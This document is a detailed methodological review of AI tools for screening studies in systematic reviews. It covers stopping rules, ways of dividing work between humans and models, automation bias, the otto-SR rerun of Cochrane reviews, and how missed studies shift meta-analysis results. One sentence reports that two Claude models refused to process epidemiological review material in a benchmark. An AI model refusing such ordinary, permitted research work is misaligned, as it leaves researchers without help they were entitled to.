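Another approach is to stop reading once the studies found so far settle the review's question, regardless of recall. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) tested this on Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*. They used 135 outcomes, each with at least five usable studies, from three public collections. For each outcome, they asked whether the test detects more than 75% of people with the disease and whether it wrongly flags fewer than 10% of people without it.

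Software ranked the records, and each time a relevant study came up, the researchers recalculated the test's accuracy from all the studies so far. Their better rule, Confidence Boundary, stops when the 95% confidence interval around the estimate no longer includes the threshold. The other, Harmonic Shrinkage, uses only the estimates. It stops when all of them so far have been on the same side of the threshold by a required margin, which narrows as studies accumulate. The table compares both with an older rule, Knee, which stops when the rate of finding relevant records drops sharply. Each cell gives the result for the detection question first, then the false-alarm question.

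| Rule | Same answer as with all the studies | Reading saved | Relevant studies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Shrinkage | 81%; 89% | 93%; 96% | 18%; 18% |
| Confidence Boundary | 93%; 97% | 74%; 85% | 42%; 31% |
| Knee (earlier-stopping version) | 98%; 99% | 75%; 75% | 91%; 91% |

Confidence Boundary usually reached the right answer with fewer than half of the studies. But on the detection question, Knee saved just as much reading as Confidence Boundary, agreed with the full evidence more often and found more than twice as many studies. Confidence Boundary was better at recognising when the evidence was too thin to justify stopping. In Repke and colleagues' wider comparison, Knee's recall was 36% or lower in a tenth of simulations, so its good results here may not carry over to other reviews.

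Confidence Boundary has a statistical weakness too. It checks the interval after every new study and stops the first time the threshold falls outside, with no correction for the repeated checks, so some of its stops will be lucky runs of early results. On the detection question it gave the wrong answer for about 10 of the 135 outcomes. That might be acceptable to a clinic that wants a quick verdict on a cheap test. A full review also has to report the size of an effect and how it varies between groups of patients, and a rule that stops at a yes or no would leave it short of the studies to do so. (Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, take the idea further by weighing the cost of reading another record against the chance that it would change the decision.)

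### What guidance and practice make of stopping rules

The third RAISE paper, published in March 2026, advises reviewers on choosing and using AI tools, and Cochrane recommends it to its authors. Nested Knowledge, a company that sells screening software, summarises RAISE in *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. According to this summary, RAISE judges the stopping criteria used in prioritised screening to be "largely overconfident" and says they fail to prevent missed records. RAISE also asks teams to state the limitations of prioritised screening if they use it, according to the summary. The company says the summary is its own interpretation and that it has no affiliation with RAISE, so the wording is worth checking against the original before it is quoted as RAISE's.

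The judgement is fair for most stopping rules. Repke and colleagues found that nearly all the rules they compared stopped too early in many cases. The hypergeometric test was an exception, as its only error in that comparison was making people read too much.

Callaghan and colleagues, a group that includes software developers and writers of review guidance, want stopping rules to specify a recall target and how confident the team can be of having reached it. They would also rule out settings that a team could choose well only if it already knew the results, such as how many irrelevant records in a row to read before stopping. Repke and colleagues list five major platforms that offer ranking, and only NACSOS has a built-in statistical stopping rule.

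Published reviews often don't report how reviewers decided when to stop screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, a survey of reviews from Cochrane and two other review organisations, found 96 that had used software to exclude records automatically. Of these, 57 gave no stopping criterion, including about 70% of the Cochrane reviews. Only seven of the 96 discussed the possible drawbacks of automatic exclusion.

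This omission is easy to repair. The EPPI Centre's guide points users to BUSCAR, a free online calculator by Max Callaghan, which takes the number of records in the search, the number read, the number of relevant ones found and the number read since the last relevant one. If a review reports those four figures, any reader can work out what recall the reviewers could claim, even if they never calculated it themselves.

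## Five ways of dividing the screening between people and the tool

When a tool gives its own verdict on each record instead of only ranking them, how a team combines those verdicts with human ones can matter as much as the tool's quality. *Optimizing the Integration of AI in a Complex Systematic Literature Review*, presented at a May 2026 conference of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, compared five arrangements on the same 862 titles and abstracts and 204 full papers. Its authors, Kuang, Mendes Pereira and colleagues, all work for IQVIA, a company that sells such reviews. Their tool was a pipeline built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, and they refined its prompts on 30 pilot records.

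The decisions of two people working independently served as the reference standard.

| Arrangement | Titles and abstracts | Full papers |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Reference standard | Reference standard |
| One person | No figures published | No figures published |
| A person and the tool, independently | Recall 98%, precision 83% | Recall 100%, precision 97% |
| The tool, then a human quality check | No figures published | No figures published |
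| The tool alone | Recall about 90%, precision about 60% | Recall 78%, precision 96% |

Kuang and colleagues set out to measure time savings, among other things, and concluded that pairing a person with the tool was more efficient, but they published no times for any arrangement. They presented the same figures again in November.

The percentages imply that about 223 of the 862 records, or 26%, were relevant. The tool alone would have missed about 22 of them, and the person and tool together would have missed four or five. If 1% of the records were relevant, the tool's precision would be only about 4%, since its specificity was about 79%.

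The two people's decisions, which served as the reference standard, also contained mistakes. The person and tool disagreed with the two people on about 51 records, and Kuang and colleagues attributed 18 of these disagreements to errors by the two people. The person and tool had dropped only four or five records that the two people kept, so at least 13 of the 18 must have been relevant records that both people had excluded. The two people therefore missed at least 5% of the relevant records. *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* calls abstract-stage decisions an insufficient standard because teams differ so much in making them.

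### The arithmetic of each arrangement

Suppose a person alone misses 13% of relevant records, as in the Cochrane Crowd trial, and a tool misses 10%. If a record goes forward whenever either keeps it, the review loses only the relevant records that both miss. If their errors are independent, the person misses 13% of the relevant records the tool misses, so together they miss 0.13 × 0.10, or 1.3%, of all relevant records.

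Assuming that the person's and the tool's errors are independent is optimistic, because a vague abstract can mislead both. If the person also misses half of the records that the tool misses, the pair loses 5%. If the person misses all of them, the pair loses 10%, the same as the tool alone. The pair's loss depends on how often the person catches the tool's mistakes, which a team can't work out from the two separate miss rates.

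In Kuang and colleagues' study, the tool missed about 10% of relevant records and the person and tool together missed about 2%, so the person also missed roughly a fifth of the records the tool missed. That is somewhat more than if their errors were independent, but much less than half. If the person was also one of the two whose decisions formed the reference standard, this estimate is too favourable, because that person's own inclusions would have helped define which records counted as relevant.

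The way a team sets up its tool can also increase the overlap. A team that revises its prompt until the model matches one person's decisions may teach the model that person's misreading of the criteria. If that person then screens the remaining records alongside the model, both are likely to make the same mistake. It is safer to tune the prompt on decisions that two people have discussed and agreed on.

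The arithmetic changes completely if people check only the records that the tool keeps. Recall can't then exceed the tool's 90%, and it falls to 0.90 × 0.87, or 78%, if the person wrongly rejects 13% of the relevant records that reach them. (Shared mistakes do less harm here. If half of the tool's misses are ones the person would have missed anyway, the person rejects fewer of the records that the tool kept, and recall is 82%.)

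The next table applies these rates to the earlier example of 10,000 records, 100 of them relevant. It assumes that the person and the tool each have a specificity of 79%, roughly what both the trial and Kuang and colleagues found, and that all errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Records people read | Relevant records lost | Irrelevant records sent to full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, either can keep | 20,000 | 2 | 3,700 |
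| One person | 10,000 | 13 | 2,100 |
| A person and the tool, either can keep | 10,000 | 1 | 3,700 |
| A person and the tool, and a colleague settles disagreements | 13,300 | 4 | 1,100 |
| The tool, then a person checks what it kept | 2,200 | 22 | 440 |
| The tool, then a person checks what it excluded | 7,800 | 1 | 3,700 |
| The tool alone | None | 10 | 2,100 |

Real pairs of screeners in the Cochrane Crowd trial lost slightly more relevant records and kept fewer irrelevant ones than the first row shows, because the two screeners' mistakes overlapped on both kinds of record.

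A "human quality check" of the tool could mean either of two rows in this table, one that loses 22 relevant records and one that loses a single record. Kuang and colleagues don't specify which records people checked in that arrangement, so a recall figure for it would have been hard to interpret anyway.

Their person-and-tool arrangement must have included some way of settling disagreements. If every record that either one kept had gone forward, specificity could not have exceeded the tool's 79%, but it was 93%. In the table, having a colleague settle disagreements loses about three more relevant records but spares the team from checking about 2,600 full papers. Many teams would accept that, but a team with only one careful reader should keep any record that either the person or the tool would keep, at least when the title and abstract leave room for doubt.

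### Dividing the work by stage

At full text, by contrast, GPT-4 kept few irrelevant papers but rejected 22% of the relevant ones. If its misses at the two stages were unrelated, GPT-4 working alone through both stages would keep only about 70% of the eligible papers (0.90 × 0.78).

A team might give people one stage of screening and the tool the other. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* tested this with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. Recall was 81% when the model screened both abstracts and full papers, and 92% when people screened the abstracts and the model then read the full papers. When the model skipped the abstracts and read every full paper, recall was 89%, but screening took 9.55 hours instead of 4.16, converting documents to text cost $303 instead of $37, and more irrelevant papers got through.

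The 92% recall should be adjusted downward, because the researchers scored the model against the final decisions of the same group that had screened the abstracts. Any eligible study the group missed during abstract screening therefore did not count as a miss. If they had missed 3% of eligible papers, as pairs did in the trial, recall would have been about 89%, the same as for the model reading everything. The gain over full automation would still be substantial.

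### When adding a person made the result worse

Younan, Gao and colleagues at Evimed Solutions, a British company, reported a very different result at ISPOR's European conference in November 2026. *Human, AI, or Both?* compared three workflows on 4,252 records from one review. A separate person adjudicated each workflow's output before the team scored it.

| Workflow | Recall | Specificity | Time per abstract | Time for all 4,252 |
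|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 64.8% | 99.8% | About 1 minute | 71 hours |
| A person and the tool | 14.3% | 99.7% | 0.15 to 0.25 minutes | 11 to 18 hours |
| The tool alone | 39.4% | 99.9% | 0.011 minutes | 47 minutes |

Here the person and tool together found barely a third as many relevant records as the tool alone. That can't happen if a vote from either is enough to keep a record and the tool is the same in both workflows. The combined workflow must have worked differently, perhaps by requiring both votes or having people review only the records the tool had kept. The adjudicator may also have thrown out relevant records.

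The times also suggest the person did not read every abstract closely. Nine to 15 seconds per abstract is well below the 30-second minimum that O'Mara-Eves and colleagues give for an experienced reviewer. Younan and colleagues conclude that people must re-screen the studies an AI-assisted workflow excludes, which would take up much of the time saved. Re-screening at a minute per study would take about 70 hours, the same as having two people screen from the beginning.

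The two-person workflow missed more than a third of the relevant records, so something about this review made every workflow unusually strict. The study is poor evidence of how well people and tools can work together in general, but it shows that "human plus AI" can describe workflows whose recall differs by more than 80 percentage points. A review that uses the phrase therefore has to state who read which records and whose vote counted.

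### The tool as second screener

Vembye and colleagues have done the most to work out when a tool can replace one of two human screeners. Their package for the statistical language R, AIscreenR, sends titles and abstracts to OpenAI's models. In its 2025 validation, they used human screening decisions from 22 reviews to work out how well people usually do. They tested the models on three psychological reviews of differing complexity, though accounts sometimes give the impression that they tested them on the 22. The models were as good as typical human screeners at detecting relevant studies, and sometimes better.

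In this benchmark, average recall was 78% for student assistants and 88% for researchers in the Danish group, and 84% for researchers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, according to Vembye's (2026) conference workshop, *How to Use Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) Models as Reliable Second Screeners*. Every model tested had a recall above 80% in every experiment. Vembye recommends using a model in a high-quality review only if its recall is above 75%.

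That threshold is reasonable for a second screener, even though a tool that just meets it misses 25% of relevant records. If the tool's errors are independent of the person's, the tool and a researcher who misses 12% would together miss 3%, about the same share as two people missed in the Cochrane Crowd trial. With an assistant who misses 22%, the pair would miss 5.5%. But if the person also misses half of the records the tool misses, the pair loses 12.5%. The threshold offers no protection if the team later lets the same tool exclude records by itself.

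A later test on a medical topic fell short of the threshold. *AIScreenR in herpes zoster HTA* tested the package with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 11,445 records from an assessment of shingles vaccines. The package found 75 of the 123 records (61%) that the human team had taken to full-text review, and kept 1,138 that the team had excluded. The paper recommends using the package to rank records rather than to replace human reading.

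Two features of the set-up probably made the result worse. About 14% of the records had no abstract, and according to the evaluation, the models tend to exclude a record when they lack information. The prompt also told the model to include a study only if it met every criterion, which a title alone can rarely show. A person would usually keep a promising title and fetch the paper, so a human partner should be good at catching these mistakes. A team can also avoid them by sending records without abstracts straight to people.

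If this weak tool alone decided which records to exclude, it would lose all 48. With the tool as a second screener, only about six of them would be lost, assuming the person working with it misses 13% of relevant records and the two make independent errors.

A team with two human screeners can add the model as a third opinion. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend this especially for novices and small teams, and report that models flagged studies the review would otherwise have lost to human error. The screeners still read every record, but they re-read only those on which the model disagrees with them. The 18 corrections in Kuang and colleagues' comparison suggest that this check can be worthwhile even after two people have screened everything.

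### What happens when people see the verdict first

All these calculations assume that the person judges each record as they would without the tool. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, undermines that assumption.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on abstract screening, *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). In it, 977 people in three groups (Western graduate students, Western professionals and Asian holders of bachelor's degrees) decided which abstracts to include. The researchers randomly assigned them to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Each person also saw some abstracts with a prestigious journal's name, some with a less prestigious one and some with none. The AI verdicts biased decisions strongly and consistently across the three groups. Journal names had little effect,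 except that people wrongly included more irrelevant abstracts when these appeared to come from a prestigious journal.

The experiment didn't test whether people do better if they judge first and see the verdict afterwards. The evidence for that comes from other kinds of decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, summarises research in which asking people to decide before seeing a recommendation reduced their over-reliance on it. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the machine's answer was much easier than doing the task alone, but could otherwise increase it. In screening, checking is not much easier, because properly checking a reason for exclusion means reading the abstract, which is most of the work of judging it.

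*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that suggests how large the effect can be. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

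It isn't clear how much the ten correct suggestions contributed, because every radiologist saw them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of early impressions directly. They asked 2,784 people to check ten carbon-emission figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. For some participants the first three figures were all correct, and for the others all three were wrong. The two groups did equally well on the remaining seven. But a person re-reading a tool's exclusions may see several hundred correct ones before the first mistake, and neither experiment tested a run that long.

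Beck and colleagues also found that participants who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong let more errors through, but they changed fewer correct figures too, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Overturning an exclusion in screening creates similar extra work, because somebody then has to fetch and read the paper. Participants who were more favourable towards AI missed more errors, while a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for which figures counted, and wrong exclusions are usually of the second kind.

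### Why visible verdicts can still look helpful

Studies often find that seeing a tool's output helps people screen. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, 15 clinicians each worked on ten review topics, choosing 10 of 30 candidate papers per topic. For half of the topics, they could see rankings and explanations from LEADS, a model trained for this kind of work. With LEADS, they found 81% of the relevant papers and took 449 seconds per topic on average, compared with 78% and 580 seconds without it.

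The gain was larger on topics that took longer. When clinicians spent more than 900 seconds on a topic, recall was 89% with LEADS and 76% without it. But LEADS changes how long a topic takes, so the topics done with and without it may not have been equally hard. The task also differed from ordinary screening because the clinicians knew they had to pick a third of a short list. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports a much larger gain, a 71% relative improvement in recall with 44% less time, but only two people took part.

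There is also some evidence that reviewers think for themselves. *Using RobotReviewer to assist humans in conducting risk of bias assessments* was a randomised study of a related task, judging how well researchers had designed their trials. Software highlighted the relevant passages, and reviewers kept about 87% of its suggestions in their final versions. The study concluded that they engaged with the suggestions and did not automatically accept them.

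These findings are compatible with automation bias, because seeing a tool's verdicts can improve a person's average performance while making them much worse at catching the tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool keeps 90 of 100 relevant records, and a person working alone would find 87. When the person can see the verdicts, they find 97% of the 90 relevant records the tool keeps but only 25% of the 10 it rejects. They find about 90 in total, three more than they would alone, and probably work faster.

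If either vote can keep a record, however, the pair finds the tool's 90 studies plus two or three of the ten it missed, for a recall of about 92.5%. If the same person had judged the records without seeing the verdicts, the pair's recall would have been 98.7%. Showing the verdicts would therefore look better in a study that measured only the person's recall, but a review team that relies on the person to catch the tool's mistakes would lose about six more studies by showing them.

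### Blind judgements and seeded records

The simplest protection is to hide the tool's verdicts until the person has recorded a decision, which adds no reading. The software can reveal each verdict right after the decision, or wait until the end of a batch so that the person does not begin to anticipate the tool's verdicts. When the person and the tool disagree, the colleague who resolves the disagreement can see both arguments without learning which came from the tool.

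*AISysRev* (2025) presents a screening tool in which language models are meant only to offer suggestions. One view, for teams that plan to read every paper, shows recommendations from several models as people screen. People still make every decision, but a team that uses this view should not count the person and the models as independent screeners.

Some published reviews blind only part of the screening. For *LLM-Assisted Scoping Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Public Health*, people judged a subset of titles without seeing the model's output, then compared their decisions with the model's. A subset is enough to measure how often the model and the people disagree, but it doesn't protect the remaining records from automation bias.

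Blinding is impossible when a reviewer re-reads the tool's exclusions, because they know the tool rejected every record in the pile. The team can instead add test records, which are relevant records falsely marked "exclude". The share of these that the reviewer marks as relevant estimates the share of the tool's real mistakes they would catch. In a simpler version of this test, the sample for Lee and Song's second surgeon included five records that had passed screening.

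Easy test records would give false reassurance, as well-known sentinel papers do. The best test records are relevant ones that the tool wrongly rejected in the pilot, provided that the reviewer did not screen the pilot. If there are too few, the team can add relevant records that human screeners disagreed about. Reading 20 records would take the reviewer 10 to 20 minutes. A reviewer who rescues all 20 probably catches at least 86% of mistakes like these, and one who rescues 10 is missing about half.

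Seeding would have resolved the doubt about the review by Oliveira and colleagues, in which one person re-read 1,960 exclusions and overturned one. If that reviewer had also caught 19 of 20 test records, the single correction would be good evidence that the model had made few mistakes. If the reviewer had caught only five, the team would have known that somebody else should re-read the exclusions without seeing the model's reasons.

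## What missed studies do to a review's conclusions: otto-SR and twelve Cochrane reviews

Doctors need a review's conclusion to be right, and recall is only an indirect measure of that, because some missed studies would not have changed the conclusion. To find out which ones matter, researchers have to recover them and redo the analysis, which few teams have done.

One prominent attempt used otto-SR, a workflow in which a user uploads search results and language models screen the records and extract data with little human input. Christian Cao, Rohit Arora and colleagues first described it in June 2025 in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* and have since revised the paper. According to the project's promotional page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers to plain text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens abstracts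 and then full papers, and OpenAI's o3-mini extracts the data.

### The comparison with human screeners

The team tested otto-SR on 32,357 records from five published reviews and compared it with graduate-level researchers. Recall was 96.7% for the tool and 81.7% for the researchers. Specificity was almost the same, at 97.9% and 98.1%, so the tool kept about two more of every thousand irrelevant records.

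The revised abstract doesn't specify how many people judged each record, but Cao's abstract for an ISPOR conference in May 2026 called the human arm "traditional dual human workflows". For a pair, 81.7% is surprisingly low, since pairs in the Cochrane Crowd trial found 97.5%. The difference may come from the reference standard, which was the original reviews' decisions after full-text screening, so a study could be lost at either of two stages. Screeners who keep 90% of the relevant studies at each stage end up with about 81%. The researchers also had to apply other people's criteria the way those people had interpreted them.

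As in other evaluations, the answer key included the original authors' oversights. The recall figures also combine five reviews, and other models' recall has varied between reviews by much more than the 15 points separating otto-SR from the researchers.

The data extraction test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies. It had a better answer key because adjudicators who were blinded to the source corrected the original reviews' data before scoring. The tool was right 93.1% of the time and the researchers 79.7%. Extraction matters here because a wrongly copied number can change a review's result as easily as a missing study can.

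### Rerunning twelve reviews

The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update the primary analysis of all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane reviews, screening 146,276 records. The tool found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25).

That range is more informative than the median because it can be used to work out how many reviews lost studies. With 12 reviews, the usual formula puts the upper quartile a quarter of the way from the ninth-lowest count to the tenth-lowest. An upper quartile of 0.25 therefore means that the ninth count was 0 and the tenth was 1, so the tool missed no studies in nine reviews and at least one in each of the other three. If all the missed studies were among the authors' 64 studies, the tool found at most 61 of the 64, a recall of 95%.

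Some of the 50 additional studies may be recent, because the team was updating the reviews as well as repeating them. But the first version of the paper reported that the original authors had probably missed a median of two eligible studies per review (interquartile range 1 to 6.5), so many of the 50 were probably oversights. If Cochrane authors overlook that many studies, the published reviews used as the answer key in the screening test probably omit eligible studies too.

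In two reviews the primary result became statistically significant, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the pooled effect no longer included "no effect". In a third, a significant result was no longer significant. Three of the 12 reviews, or 25%, therefore changed, but with so few reviews the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The changes can't all be attributed to missed studies, because the rerun also used newly extracted data and possibly studies that did not exist at the time of the original search.

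### What people checked

The first version of the paper concluded that language models could "autonomously conduct and update" systematic reviews, and Cao's conference abstract called their performance superhuman. The revised abstract uses neither phrase and describes more human work. Two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews, and two people verified the screening and extraction outputs before the team pooled the results. The models and human reviewers therefore produced the three changed results together.

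| | Original authors included the study | Original authors excluded the record or never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| otto-SR included it | Two people verified the output | Two people reviewed the discrepancy |
| otto-SR excluded it | Two people reviewed the discrepancy | No check |

The unchecked cell holds nearly all of the 146,276 records, including any eligible study that both the tool and the original authors rejected.

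The overlap method applied earlier to the gaze review gives a rough estimate of how many eligible studies both the tool and the authors missed. If the tool missed three of the authors' 64 studies and found 53 that they did not have, the estimate is about three (3 × 53 / 61), or more if the tool and the authors tend to miss the same studies. To confirm by random sampling, with 95% confidence, that fewer than six eligible studies remained among 146,000 records, somebody would have to read about 57,000 of them and find none. Running a different model over the shared exclusions and reading whatever it keeps would take much less work, but it would give no statistical bound on the number missed.

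Agreement between two runs of one model is weaker still. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI tools that analyse heart scans, ran the same model twice with the same instruction on 3,785 additional records, and both runs excluded 3,054 of them. The only check on these exclusions was an AI re-reading of 100, which found none eligible. The review acknowledges that agreement can't expose errors common to both runs. Even if the re-reading was correct, the upper confidence limit of 3.6% would allow about 110 eligible records among the 3,054.

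A team starting a new review would have even less protection than the rerun had. The studies that otto-SR wrongly excluded came to light only because the original reviews had already found them. Without an earlier review to compare against, the bottom row of the table would be one unchecked group, with wrong and correct exclusions mixed together.

### Outside criticism and newer models

No outside team appears to have replicated the results, and the tool's limited availability makes that difficult. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a guide for health librarians, describes the tool as still unreleased in 2026. The guide's author spoke to the developers but could not assess otto-SR without access to it. When Cochrane chose software for its own testing, it gave otto-SR 7 out of 10 for alignment with the RAISE guidance, one point below the highest score awarded, according to Cochrane slides published by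 the National Academies. That score was based on a submission, not on a test of the tool's screening.

Cao and colleagues' first version and the conference abstract also claimed that otto-SR did about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) notes that this assumes one year per review. A review may take a year to finish without anyone working on it full time. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes another automated pipeline, puts a traditional review at about 1,100 person-hours over 67 weeks. Twelve such reviews would take about 13,200 hours, or about seven work-years. The two days presumably also exclude the time pairs of people spent verifying the results.

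By contrast, Cochrane's editor-in-chief reports in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* that, in Cochrane's own trials of AI tools, the whole process has so far taken longer than manual work, because both the tools and their users need long training. The editor-in-chief also objects that most tools are proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether a tool tends to favour trials whose results suit a particular drug company.

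Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M University library, raised another criticism, telling The New Republic that AI tools give a "false sense that everything has been searched" when they lack access to all the databases. Her criticism applies less to otto-SR, which screens search results that its user uploads, but no screening tool can find a study that the search missed. Elicit, testing its own product on 994 Cochrane reviews in May 2026, reported 95% recall for its search, 97% for abstract screening and 99% for full-text screening. If the last two figures are also recall, about 91% of the eligible studies would remain after all three steps, and the search would lose slightly more of them than the two screening stages combined.

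GPT-4.1 was several generations old by late 2026, and newer models may well screen better, but the evidence on them is mixed. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and four open models on infectious disease reviews. Kimi K2.5 was best at screening abstracts, and gpt-oss-120b was best at screening full papers. The models were weakest at extraction, where none had an average F1 above 0.67 for putting the right values in the right fields.

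That task was harder than extracting trial results because one paper may report separate fatality rates for several age groups and places. The score therefore isn't directly comparable with otto-SR's 93.1%. Two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, refused to process the material. The researchers concluded that the models they tested were not reliable enough to work unsupervised in epidemiology. *meta-pipe* includes five mandatory human steps, and its developers were still testing it against published Cochrane reviews in June 2026.

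### A worked example: losing a small study and losing a large one

Suppose five trials each report how many points a treatment lowers pain scores compared with a placebo. A meta-analysis combines the five results into a weighted average. In the simplest version, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so precise trials count for more.

| Trial | People | Effect on pain score | Standard error | Weight | Share of total weight |
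|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 55% |
| B | 100 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 14% |
| C | 100 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 14% |
| D | 100 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 14% |
| E | 25 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 3% |

Multiplying each effect by its weight and adding the results gives −9.25. Dividing by the total weight of 7.25 gives a pooled effect of −1.28. Its standard error is 1/√7.25, or 0.37, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pooled effect.

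| Trials found | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | −1.28 | −2.00 to −0.55 | Yes |
| All except E | −1.21 | −1.96 to −0.47 | Yes |
| All except A | −1.00 | −2.09 to 0.09 | No |

Recall is 80% in both of the last two rows. Missing trial E moves the estimate by only 0.06 points, even though its result was the most extreme of the five. Missing trial A makes a significant result non-significant, mostly because the interval gets much wider. The estimate falls by only about a fifth, so the change looks milder judged by effect size than by significance alone.

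The direction of the missing result matters too. Suppose the team has found all five trials and wonders whether it missed a sixth. To make the pooled result non-significant, a missing trial of 25 people would have to find that the treatment made pain about 15 points worse. A trial of 100 people would have to find it 3.6 points worse, and a trial of 400 people 0.7 points worse. If the missing trials found no effect, they would need about 1,500 participants in total to make the result non-significant, twice as many as the review already has.

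Any team can do this calculation before deciding whether to keep searching. The example assumes that all the trials measure the same true effect. Many reviews use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between trials and spreads the weight more evenly. If the true effects varied with a standard deviation of one point, trial A's share of the weight would fall from 55% to 32% and trial E's would rise from 3% to 8%, so missing a small study would matter somewhat more.

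### What happened in real reviews

Gates, Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening*, tried the experiment on reviews from their own centre in Alberta. They used Abstrackr, an older machine-learning tool, to simulate a workflow in which a senior reviewer reads the records the tool predicts to be relevant and a second reviewer reads everything the senior reviewer or the tool has rejected. The workflow missed zero to three of the studies in each final report and saved a median of 26 hours.

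Only one of the missed studies had contributed to meta-analyses of primary outcomes, and it appeared in eight, all in the same review. Removing it considerably changed one of the eight, where the pooled effect went from −1.53 (95% confidence interval −2.92 to −0.15) to −1.17 (−2.70 to 0.36) and was no longer statistically significant. If the weights worked as in the example above, the missing study carried about 18% of the weight and had found an effect roughly twice the original pooled effect.

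One missed study is too little evidence for a general rate, as Gates and colleagues acknowledge. Their data on which studies Abstrackr misjudged may be more useful. Across 16 reviews, the tool's own predictions correctly identified 88% of the included studies with a high or unclear risk of bias but only 80% of those with a low risk. It also did better on trials (91%) than on observational studies (79%). The studies it missed therefore included a disproportionate share of the best-conducted ones. Gates and colleagues called several of these patterns paradoxical, and the patterns may not hold for language models.

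*Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes an older check of human reviews, in which Ford and colleagues redid 16 meta-analyses from eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the reviews had missed 22 eligible trials between them and wrongly included 35, and there were 80 data extraction errors. Correcting all of these errors changed the pooled estimate by at least 10% in five of the 16 meta-analyses and reversed the statistical significance of four (25%). The share was the same in the otto-SR rerun, though the match is partly luck given the small numbers. In both cases several kinds of error contributed, and the missed studies alone might have changed fewer results.

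### The Canadian evaluation of rapid reviews

The National Collaborating Centre for Methods and Tools (NCCMT), a Canadian public health body affiliated with McMaster University, set out to measure directly how missed studies affect a review's conclusions. The centre has a practical interest in the answer because it has used a ranking feature of the DistillerSR software in 30 rapid reviews, as it reports in *Learning on the job*.

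*Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screening* (2025) describes six rapid reviews in which the centre had two people screen each record. At several points during each review, the centre copied the project and let the software screen the remaining records, excluding those below a chosen likelihood of relevance. It tried thresholds from 60% to 95%. A second feature looked for records that might have been wrongly excluded. The team then used the human decisions to count the studies that the software would have missed, and assessed whether leaving them out would have changed the review's key findings.

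The title also refers to certainty, which reviewers usually rate from high to very low. Certainty can drop even when the conclusion stays the same. In the worked example, a team that missed trial A would still report that the treatment probably reduces pain by about a point, but the interval around that estimate would include no benefit, so a careful team would lower its certainty rating. An evaluation limited to whether the main finding had changed would overlook this drop.

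So far, the centre has published only preliminary results, from June 2025. In one review, the software correctly excluded about 2,600 of 4,100 studies at a threshold of 80%, and people spent 47 hours on screening. These figures measure workload, and the centre had not yet reported any effect on findings or certainty, so the evaluation doesn't yet show that AI screening leaves the conclusions of rapid reviews intact.

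### Stopping when more reading isn't worth its cost

If a review can miss some studies without its conclusions changing, a team doesn't need to aim for a fixed recall. The confidence-based rules described earlier end screening once the studies found so far settle the question. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, June 2026) also takes into account the cost of reading the next record and the cost of a wrong decision.

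Their example is a clinic deciding whether to adopt a diagnostic test, which it should do if the test detects more than 75% of people with the disease. After each relevant study, the software updates the meta-analysis and calculates the probability *b* that the test is good enough. It then works out the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better the decision would be, on average, if the clinic knew the truth before deciding:

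EVPI = min(*b* × (*B* + *L*<sub>g</sub>), (1 − *b*) × (*G* + *L*<sub>r</sub>))

*B* is the benefit of adopting a good test and *L*<sub>g</sub> is the loss from rejecting one. *G* is the gain from rejecting a poor test and *L*<sub>r</sub> is the loss from adopting one. The reviewer continues only while *ρ* × EVPI is greater than *c*, where *ρ* is the chance that the next record contains usable data and *c* is the cost of reading it.

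Suppose all four payoffs are 0.25 and reading a record costs 0.0001. When the clinic has no idea whether the test is good enough (*b* = 0.5), EVPI is 0.25, and it is worth reading the next record if it has at least a 1 in 2,500 chance of being useful. When the clinic is 95% sure, EVPI falls to 0.025, and the chance must be at least 1 in 250.

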